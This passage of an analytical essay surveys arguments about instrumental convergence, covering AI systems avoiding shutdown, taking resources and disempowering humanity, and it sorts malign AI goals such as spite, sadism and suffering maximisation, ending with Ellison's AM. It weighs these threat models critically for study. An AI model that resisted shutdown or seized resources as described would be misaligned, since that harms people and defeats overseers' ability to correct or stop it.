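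Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. He called them convergent instrumental values instead and listed five, each with exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most terminal goals | When an agent might do without it |
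|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same terminal goal | A future self with a different goal would not serve the present one | A different goal would make others trust the agent |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions make success more likely | It can get reliable advice, or thinking costs too much |
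| Improving technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| Acquiring resources | Matter and energy can become whatever the goal requires | It cannot collect them cheaply, or rivals already have them |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can do without intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

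### The premises of the argument

The argument about resources has four premises:

- The agent has a goal that concerns the world, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve this goal best.
- More resources would help it to achieve more of the goal, or to achieve it with greater certainty.
- It is capable enough to recognize this and to obtain the resources.
- Judged by its own goal, the resources are worth more than it would cost to obtain them.

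If all four are true, the agent will seek more resources. To conclude that it would harm people, we also have to assume that it cares too little about what they would lose.

Bostrom considers an objection to the second premise. People often accumulate wealth to gain status, friends or influence, so a superintelligence with no society to impress might want only enough computing power to run its own mind. He replies that advanced technology could turn raw matter into faster computers, backup systems, defences or new simulated lives. These projects could easily use more resources than one planet has.

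Bostrom's case for the fourth premise depends on self-replicating spacecraft. A superintelligence would need to build and launch only one successful probe, whose copies could then colonize much of the observable universe. Because this would take so little effort, expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful. Bostrom applies this conclusion mainly to a superintelligence without serious rivals, and admits that competition between superintelligences could change it in ways that nobody fully understands.

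### Useful things that nobody pursues

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal to the conclusion that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because the money isn't worth more to him than the time it would take to earn, and he could fail. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way.

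The philosopher Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have more than one goal. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

A common reply is that obtaining resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about drawbacks that the agent minds for their own sake, such as breaking a promise. It is less convincing about the time an attempt takes or the chance that it will fail, since greater capability would reduce both, whatever the agent wanted.

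### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

*The Basic AI Drives* and *The Superintelligent Will* make the argument informally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model it mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent act in each one. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, and its total utility is the sum of these. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region.

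Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if the agent can collect them without a lasting loss and they would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. They give solar panels as an example of a temporary loss, since the panels use energy at first but later return it.

A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In the following case, the agent starts with no energy and scores a point for each 1 in its own region.

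| Plan | Agent's region | People's region | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Leave the people's region alone | 1 X 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 |
| Burn the people's region | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 |

If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn one bit to change another, but burning the people's region gives it enough energy to change all three of its own bits.

Caring slightly about the people's region would not necessarily protect it. Let *u* be the best score the agent can achieve without outside resources, *v* its score with them, and Δ the largest difference that the state of the people's region could make to its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan still takes something from the region if

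*v* > *u* + Δ

Here *v* is 3 and *u* is 1, so the agent would take something whenever Δ was less than 2. A larger Δ might not help the people either. An agent that valued 1s in their region would change their bits to 1s and burn some of the others, even if the people wanted a different pattern.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone just because there is far more energy in space. An agent that can have both will take both, unless taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter.

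These results follow quite directly from the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the results will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent is a perfect maximizer outside the world it acts on, and that resources can only add to what it can do. Its utility depends on how the regions end up, so it does not mind working to acquire resources or owning them. An agent that did mind could behave quite differently.

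### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what is best for most goals in a given environment. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent starting from a particular state could do on average across many reward functions:

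POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

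Suppose an AI can either switch itself off and stay in the state Off forever, or stay on and then settle permanently in A, B or C. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of being on is 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers, because the AI can pick the best of A, B and C.

The same example can show which first move is best for most goals. Suppose the AI cares only about which of the four final states it reaches, and the states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders.

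| First move | Final states still available | Assignments in which this move leads to the best state |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Stay on | A, B, C | 18 of 24 |

Each final state is best in six of the assignments. Staying on keeps three final states available, so it is the better choice in 18 assignments, or three quarters of the total. If staying on kept nine final states available, that share would rise to nine tenths.

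Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two moves lead to separate parts of the environment, and the part reached by the first move contains a relabelled copy of the part reached by the second. Then for any starting assumption about the rewards, at least as many ways of swapping rewards between states favour the first move as favour the second. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with a single future, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

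The theorem concerns perfectly optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that training need not produce agents that are close to optimal, and they extend the analysis to other kinds of decision-maker. A larger gap in the argument is the step from keeping options open to taking resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that plan far enough ahead would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but, as Thorstad notes, they offer little argument for this.

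### Agents with random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He treats her desires as a random draw in which every possible history of the world has the same expected value to her, and her opinion of one history reveals nothing about her opinion of another. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, however elaborate their consequences.

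Random desires still make some choices more likely than others. Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An action that might lead to many histories has an expected utility close to average, because the good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. An action with only one possible result can be much better or worse than average, so when there are three or more options, it is more often the best and more often the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent makes the future more predictable, and suspects that becoming more intelligent might make it less predictable.

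Sia also tends to keep her current desires. If she would certainly choose prize *a* after changing them, but could choose either *a* or *b* if she kept them, keeping them gives her two possible histories to pick from instead of one. If the values of all three histories are drawn in the same way, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

The third bias resembles the result about keeping options open. Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. She will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the one she likes best. But Gallow points out that preferring more choices is not the same as preferring to stay alive. In one example, Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and gives her the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans involve playing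 at least once, so she will probably play.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also warns that a more likely outcome can still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Commenters on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of the decisions in it included anything like acquiring resources or improving technology. They also thought he was comparing the wrong things. In the example with four final states, the plan "switch off" beats the plan "stay on and settle in A" in exactly half of the 24 assignments, and any two complete plans are evenly matched in this way, as Gallow's result implies. But instrumental convergence is a claim about how the best plans begin, and the best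 plan begins with staying on in 18 of the 24 assignments.

One commenter proposed a better test, in which an agent has a million turns to edit a world made up of a thousand numbers. It could use an early turn to develop technology that made all its later edits more powerful. The commenter expected this investment to be worthwhile for most random goals. Gallow answered that he did not know. More plans begin with the investment, which counts in its favour, but its results might be less predictable.

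The commenters are right that Gallow's result about pairs of plans does not settle whether most goals call for resources. But their own test uses a reliable investment that takes one turn out of a million, so it shows convergence where resources are quick and reliable to acquire. Some of them also questioned treating desires as random. A real agent would probably value similar histories similarly, and its desires would come from how its developers trained it, which might make dangerous desires common or rare.

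### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea without assuming much about the agent's desires or environment. He considers a random agent that maximizes expected utility, could have any goal, and is not biased in advance towards any outcome. He describes a situation by the "lotteries" it offers, meaning the sets of probabilities the agent could give the possible outcomes through its choices. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

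Tarsney makes this precise. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to doing this, since they help with almost anything. Survival fits the first description, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and can also choose to act.

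These results also imply that an agent might take risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 if it stays in its present position, 0.9 if it gains more power, and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try as long as the chance of failure is below one third, since (1 − 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.6.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

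An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Predicting which situation an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its desires.

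The prediction is stronger for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which would make almost every goal easier to achieve. Even then, Tarsney allows that an agent might decline to seize power if it already had excellent prospects or if doing so had major drawbacks. He thinks we might learn relatively little from the argument in a world of many powerful agents, where none could hope to dominate and trying to would mean giving up a quiet life.

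Gaining power in his sense does not always reduce someone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. An agent might also dislike the very act of seeking power, though Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about its goals has no more reason to expect this than a liking for power.

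### The stronger claim behind predictions of catastrophe

Tarsney leaves open whether real AIs would be dangerous. In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad examines the argument that they would permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The third claim doesn't follow from the second, since many people want money but few rob banks to get it and hardly any try to rule the world.

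One defence of the third claim starts from the difficulty of giving AIs the right goals. Thorstad agrees that training often goes somewhat wrong. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. But an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also have the wrong goal, and it would hardly destroy humanity over it. To do that, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this harm.

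Thorstad thinks language models understand human values too well to make such extreme mistakes easily. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would have good reason not to tell them.

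His objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues are stronger. He argues that avoiding shutdown matters mainly when an AI is already pursuing something terrible, because people might then fail to stop it. The theorem does not show that the AI would pursue something terrible. An agent could seek power in the theorem's sense to save whales or help people.

He also shows how much the count depends on how someone models the environment. If designers replace the single state Off with a "Dreamland" of four harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, from which the AI can never return, the best of the seven final states has a four in seven chance of being in Dreamland. Most reward functions would then favour a harmless retirement. If this would work on real AIs, the danger has an easy solution. But if a clever AI would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same,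 the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he would commit a crime. This doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

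Thorstad's objections mainly concern how often dangerous goals will occur. They are much weaker against a conditional version of the argument, in which we specify an agent's goal and ask whether more resources would serve it. A superintelligence that wanted as many paperclips as possible would still have a reason to take Earth's matter, even if good training made such agents extremely rare.

### Which goals the argument applies to

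For a given goal, the strength of the argument depends largely on three features.

The first is whether the agent ever runs out of uses for resources. Someone who wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer, while someone who wants one cup of coffee soon has enough. If an agent has many goals and even one is open-ended, it can use whatever resources the others leave over. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* describes a superintelligence with perhaps millions of strange preferences, which would want the whole universe for the sake of those that nothing could fully satisfy. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined that even an AI with one finite task, proving the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers (unproved at the time), might turn the planet into computers. Such an AI would want more computers because the task is hard or because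 it wants greater certainty, and would stop wanting them if it were content with an easily found proof.

A goal's reach in space and time also matters. An agent that cares about what happens everywhere has a direct use for distant galaxies, while one that cares only about its own planet could use them at most indirectly, for example to strengthen its defences. A goal that expires this evening leaves no time to collect anything from another star. Bostrom shows that an agent which discounts the future need not ever stop expanding, because it discounts the resources spent on a far-future probe as well as the gain. But the gain comes later than the spending, so an impatient agent might never launch the first probe. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources now and returns 1,000 units in a century. At a discount of 1% a year, the return is worth about 366 units today. At 10% a year it is worth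 about 0.03 units, so the agent does not launch the probe.

The remaining feature is whether the agent minds using resources. In the model with regions, acquiring more has no downside for the agent unless it damages something the agent values. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the exceptions to Omohundro's argument. A weaker dislike of using resources can also make an agent stop acquiring them. If each extra unit of energy lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount, the agent will stop once the benefit of another unit falls below that amount, but it will keep going if the benefit always stays above it.

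None of these features depends on whether the agent is kind, indifferent or cruel. A tormentor that wanted ever more victims would have the same reason as the paperclip maximizer to build probes. A jailer that wanted to hold one group of captives for a year, and disliked using more energy than it needed, would have little reason to leave the planet.

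## Kinds of malign goal and what each would need

Malign goals differ in the resources they require, what counts as harm, who is to be harmed and whether the victims must stay alive. The last three differences largely determine what an agent with such a goal would do.

### Spite, sadism and harm for other reasons

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Sadism is a terminal preference for others to suffer, at least under some conditions. The two usually go together because nearly everyone wants not to suffer, but an act can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will publish her novel, and after her death he burns the manuscript purely because she wanted it published. He has acted out of spite,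 but a sadist would gain nothing from this because she never finds out and doesn't suffer.

Neither definition requires enjoyment. A judge who wants a murderer to suffer only because he thinks the murderer deserves it is a sadist in this broad sense, even if the thought gives him no pleasure. A machine without feelings could also be a sadist in this sense.

Spite and sadism can be general (a wish to frustrate anyone's preferences), retributive (a wish to harm those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm) or directed at members of a particular group. Macé and colleagues think that a wish to do great harm to everyone is rare in humans. The desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere, and hatred of outsiders seems to have played a large part in genocides.

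Retribution can have a great many targets. A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* asked people in six countries whether humans should build a hell, if none exists, to punish the evil forever. It then counted the respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures are shaky, since only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the inclusion criteria, many gave inconsistent answers, and people can agree with an abstract statement without having to act on it.

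A lot of harm is done without spite or sadism. One test is whether the agent would still do the harm if it gained nothing else by it. A burglar who knocks out a guard would leave him alone if the safe were already open. The paperclip maximizer would ignore people who had nothing it could use and could not get in its way. A government that punishes crimes only to deter others has no reason to punish anyone in secret, but a vengeful agent would still want to, even if it lost something by doing so.

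The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes a similar experiment on people, in which Buckels and colleagues let participants blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on one of the "dark" personality traits, only the sadists turned up the noise when they realized that the opponent would not fight back. Only they were also willing to spend extra time and effort for the chance to blast the opponent.

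*Outraged AI* (2025) describes a costly-punishment task for people and language models. The participant sees how someone has divided 30 points with another player, and can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of the participant's own 10 points. Punishing earns the participant no points, but they may be doing it to enforce fairness for other people's benefit, so their willingness to give up points is not enough to establish spite.

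Any such test has to include whatever triggers the preference, because a vengeful agent might treat everyone well until somebody wronged it. The test can also produce false alarms. An agent might punish every betrayal, even when punishment gains it nothing, because it does better overall if others know that it always punishes. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and say researchers still need good ways to distinguish this from spite.

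Human revenge is hard to classify for the same reason. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people choosing a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future offences. Players in economic games also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Deterrence may well explain why humans evolved a desire for revenge, but many people now seem to want it for its own sake.

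### Five malign goals

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates what destructive people want to do from their reasons for wanting it. They may want to kill much of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause human extinction, and someone who wants one of these need not want the others. A superintelligence could have any of these aims, or others that no human group could hope to achieve. The table compares five possible terminal goals.

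| Goal | Resources needed | Would the agent ever finish? | Would it keep victims alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill all humans | Enough to defeat humanity | Yes, when no humans are left | No |
| End all life anywhere | Enough to reach and watch every accessible planet | Probably not, since life could start again | No |
| Torment particular beings | Enough to hold them and keep them alive | Only if the goal has a time limit | Yes |
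| Maximize total suffering | Everything within reach | No | Only if they suffer efficiently |
| Frustrate whatever others want | Depends on what they want and how powerful they are | Depends on how it keeps score | Depends on what they want |

An agent that wanted to kill all humans would need a great deal of power by human standards, but it would have no direct use for other stars, because all humans live on or near one planet. After killing everyone, it would have little left to do except make sure that nobody had survived and that nothing could bring humans back. Humans would fare no better than under the paperclip maximizer, but other animals and any civilizations elsewhere would fare much better, because this agent would have no reason to harm them unless they got in its way.

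A small change to the goal would make the agent far more expansionist. If its utility were the number of humans it had killed, extinction would be bad by its own standards, because no one would be left to kill. It would do better to breed people in order to kill them, and it could use any number of planets for that. How far an agent would expand therefore depends heavily on whether it wants the world to be in a certain state or wants to cause as many harms as possible.

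An agent that wants to end all life everywhere would have to leave Earth, even if it wants little for itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of sustaining life. The agent would have to visit them, but it could leave most of the matter on the way untouched, so it would spread widely without consuming much. It could never get everywhere, because the expansion of the universe limits how much of space anyone can reach (Baumann 2018, *A typology of s-risks*).

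Life might also start again on a planet the agent had sterilized, so the agent would have to post guards or make the planet permanently uninhabitable. The guards could stay indefinitely if machines do not count as life. Otherwise, the agent would eventually have to destroy its guards and itself, and could then no longer stop life from returning.

Tormenting particular beings could take very little energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a thousand captives would use about 100 kilowatts. Sustaining them for a trillion years would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a hundredth of a second. Food production, buildings and medical care would multiply the energy needed, but the total would still be tiny by astronomical standards. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that advanced AI could let fanatics punish their enemies, perhaps forever, "at relatively small cost."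 Defence might require the most resources, if other powerful agents wanted to free the captives.

An agent that wanted to torment its victims would have to protect them from illness, accidents and suicide. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes future societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or heal slaves of every injury so that their owners can hurt them again. The computer AM treats its captives similarly in Ellison's story. The agent would finish if its goal were to torment its victims for a year. Tormenting them for as long as possible would be a goal it never finished, but it still wouldn't need more than one galaxy.

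An agent that wanted as much suffering as possible would be as expansionist as the paperclip maximizer, because every extra star would add as much suffering as the last. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and on that estimate a galaxy of 100 billion such stars could support 10³⁶.

An agent that maximizes suffering would probably not keep humans. Sotala and Gloor discuss a suggestion by Carl Shulman that advanced civilizations could design matter to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. Human bodies evolved to survive and reproduce, so they are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce suffering. The agent would then have the same reason as the paperclip maximizer to take people apart and use their atoms for something else.

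If the agent wanted to maximize average suffering instead, one victim might be enough. Killing everyone who suffered less than the average would raise the average, and the agent could repeat this until only the being that suffered most was left. It would want more resources only if they could make that being suffer more.

An agent that wanted to frustrate others' wishes would have no fixed plan, since it would have a reason to kill people who wanted to live but keep alive those who wanted to die. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes the version with a single victim as "pure spite", in which an agent behaves as though it were minimizing another agent's utility function. Armstrong's anti-agent is much the same.

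An agent that wanted to frustrate others' goals would need different resources depending on what its victims wanted. A loudspeaker would be enough against a monk who wanted only silence, but frustrating a paperclip maximizer might require keeping matter away from it in every galaxy both agents could reach. The agent would also need to understand its victims well, or they could trick it by pretending to want what they feared.

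An agent that wanted as few wishes as possible to come true might be satisfied once it had killed everyone. One that wanted to frustrate as many wishes as possible would want to create more people with more wishes, and it would never finish.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Killing all humans or ending all life would cause no further suffering once the victims were dead. Agents with the other three goals could make suffering last for billions of years, but duration alone would not make them s-risks, a term Sotala and Gloor reserve for severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. A thousand captives would be too few, however cruelly the agent treated them. Baumann does not count present-day animal farming either, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

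Sotala and Gloor argue that some such outcomes would be worse than extinction. They compare a civilization with a person, for whom some conditions can be worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients were judging what they expected such a life to be like, and living it may be different. Sotala and Gloor also point to people who have chosen euthanasia in countries that allow it.

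"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" distinguishes three kinds of outcome. An "astronomical suffering outcome" involves a vast amount of suffering, even if most people are happy. For example, if 10²⁵ minds lived around one star and one in a million lived in hellish conditions, 10¹⁹ minds would be suffering, roughly a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. In a "net suffering outcome", people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber those with mostly happy lives at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, mostly suffering lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Classical utilitarians, who weigh total happiness against total suffering, might accept astronomical numbers of miserable lives if there were even more happy ones, but they would always want to avoid the pan-generational outcome.

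An indifferent superintelligence could also bring about any of the three. Baumann calls an s-risk agential if somebody causes the suffering on purpose and incidental if it is a by-product. Sotala and Gloor discuss simulations that contain suffering minds, and worker programs that an indifferent superintelligence might build to feel pain if pain were the most efficient way to control their behaviour. How much suffering this would cause depends partly on how simple a program can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

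A suffering maximizer might be no worse than a paperclip maximizer for people alive when it took over, since either would probably kill them. The two would differ in what they built afterwards. A paperclip maximizer that could run its factories without conscious workers would fill space with paperclips without creating anything that suffers.

It is hard to tell whether malign or indifferent agents are the greater source of s-risk. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to give an AI the intended goal would not produce one that wants suffering. But a suffering maximizer would devote all its resources to causing suffering. Suppose indifferent agents are a thousand times as likely to take over, both kinds would control the same resources, and each unit of resources used on suffering minds causes the same amount of suffering.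 If indifferent agents used a millionth of their resources on such minds, suffering maximizers would still account for a thousand times as much expected suffering. If indifferent agents used 1%, they would account for ten times as much as the maximizers.

Shulman's suggestion also gives some reason for hope. If civilizations set aside resources for pleasure or suffering at maximum efficiency, and pleasure takes no more energy than suffering, even a weak preference for pleasure could produce more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, but reply that the same technology makes astronomical suffering more likely, because someone could use it to extort concessions from agents who care about suffering.

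An extortionist creates suffering on purpose but does not want it for its own sake, and would normally stop if the suffering brought it no benefit. It could still do enormous harm if its demands were refused. How often negotiations break down like this depends partly on how spiteful the agents are.

### Spite in a negotiation

Fighting usually destroys some of what is at stake, so both sides could in principle do better by agreeing to divide it. Clifton asks why intelligent agents would fail to agree. They might misjudge each other's strength or determination, be unable to trust each other's promises, or commit themselves to incompatible demands. Spite makes all of these problems worse because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides prefer to fighting.

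Suppose two agents can divide 100 units of resources or fight over them. A fight destroys 40 units and leaves each agent with 30 in expectation. Each agent's utility is

own share − λ × other agent's share

where λ (lambda) measures how spiteful it is. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) attributes a model of this type, in which agents put a positive or negative weight on other people's payoffs, to Levine. An agent that receives *x* leaves 100 − *x* for the other, so it will accept a share of *x* if

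*x* − λ(100 − *x*) ≥ 30 − 30λ

The right-hand side is its utility from fighting. Rearranging gives the smallest share it will accept:

*x* = (30 + 70λ)/(1 + λ)

| λ of both agents | Smallest share each accepts | Shares for the first agent that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.5 | about 43 | about 43 to 57 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 2 | about 57 | None |

When λ is 1, an agent cares only about the difference between the two shares. A fight and an even split both leave a difference of zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. If both agents have a λ above 1, each demands more than half, so no peaceful split exists. They would fight even if fighting destroyed all 100 units, because each would gain more from the other's loss than it would lose from its own.

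In this model, a peaceful split exists whenever the product of the two agents' λs is at most 1, even if one agent is more spiteful than the other. An agent with no spite can always find a split that a spiteful opponent will accept, but the range of acceptable splits narrows as the opponent becomes more spiteful. As the opponent's λ grows without limit, the range shrinks to a single split of 70 to 30, which leaves the agent without spite no better off than fighting. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely and is more concerned about milder spite.

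Mild spite matters most when the agents know little about each other. Suppose one agent is stronger than it looks and would end a fight with 45 units, leaving the other with 15. Its opponent doesn't know this and offers an even split of 50 units each. Without spite, the stronger agent would accept, because 50 is more than 45. With a λ of 0.5, it would need about 58 to accept, so it would reject the offer and fight. Even an equally spiteful opponent would have offered 60 if it had known the other's strength.

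In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks mistakes like this are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. He also thinks the two sides would have trouble making credible promises to each other.

Other preferences can have a similar effect. Clifton mentions unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent forever than accept any settlement except the one they want. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, people who regard a site or doctrine as sacred may treat even a minor compromise as a betrayal. Two such groups could want the same site and find no division that both would accept, even if neither wished the other harm.

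Spite can also prevent ordinary trade. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) gives examples of markets with large potential gains in which no trading equilibrium exists. A trader may offer nothing if it would dislike the other side's gain more than it would value the goods it received.

Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, find a similar problem with auctions. In some auctions the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who expects to lose can bid higher just to make the winner pay more. Aradhye and colleagues looked for rules that would be immune to spite while ensuring that nobody lost by taking part and that honest bidding was in each bidder's interest. They proved that if such rules must also either treat all bidders alike or be efficient, the only ones that work never sell the item.

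Yet some spite may protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose an agent without spite makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It needs to offer only 30 units to another agent without spite, but about 43 to one with a λ of 0.5, so the spiteful agent gets more without a fight. This works only if the agent making the offer knows about the spite. If it offers 35 by mistake, the spiteful agent refuses, and the agent that made the offer gets 30 units instead of 65.

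Macé and colleagues accept that making a well-intentioned AI less spiteful could lead hostile competitors to offer it worse deals. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may be unable to tell how spiteful it is or may already have committed to their demands. The drawback also disappears if the AI has bad goals, since people would then have less reason to want it to bargain well. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm overall.

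To protect itself this way, an agent has to be willing to leave its opponent with less, but it need not be sadistic. It might not need to be spiteful either, because an agent with a λ of zero could get the same 43 units by committing to refuse anything lower, provided that others believed the commitment.

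## Malevolent superintelligences in fiction

Novelists imagined superintelligences with several of these goals decades before researchers classified them. A story usually gives its machine a history, a motive and some victims, and readers can check whether these fit together, although the story is not evidence of how real machines will behave. Some of the best-known fictional machines fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. HAL 9000, for example, runs a single spaceship, and one of its astronauts outwits it. A more capable agent could have the same goals.

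### A jailer with five captives

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) first appeared in the magazine *If* and won a Hugo Award the following year. In the story, the United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to manage a world war that has become too complicated for people. The computers grow until they honeycomb the planet, then become a single conscious machine, which calls itself AM, as in "I think, therefore I am." It kills everyone except four men and one woman, whom it keeps inside itself and stops from ageing.

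The story begins in the 109th year of the group's captivity. AM starves them for months without letting them die. It has turned Benny, once a brilliant professor, into something like an ape, and it blinds him when he tries to climb out. When it finally leads the group to canned food, it gives them nothing to open the cans with.

AM's one long speech describes the extent of its hatred but not the cause. Ted, the narrator, explains the cause, which he says he understood when AM entered his mind. People had given AM the ability to think but nothing to do with its thoughts. It could not wander, wonder or belong anywhere. It killed almost everyone in a rage, found that it was still trapped, and took revenge on the survivors.

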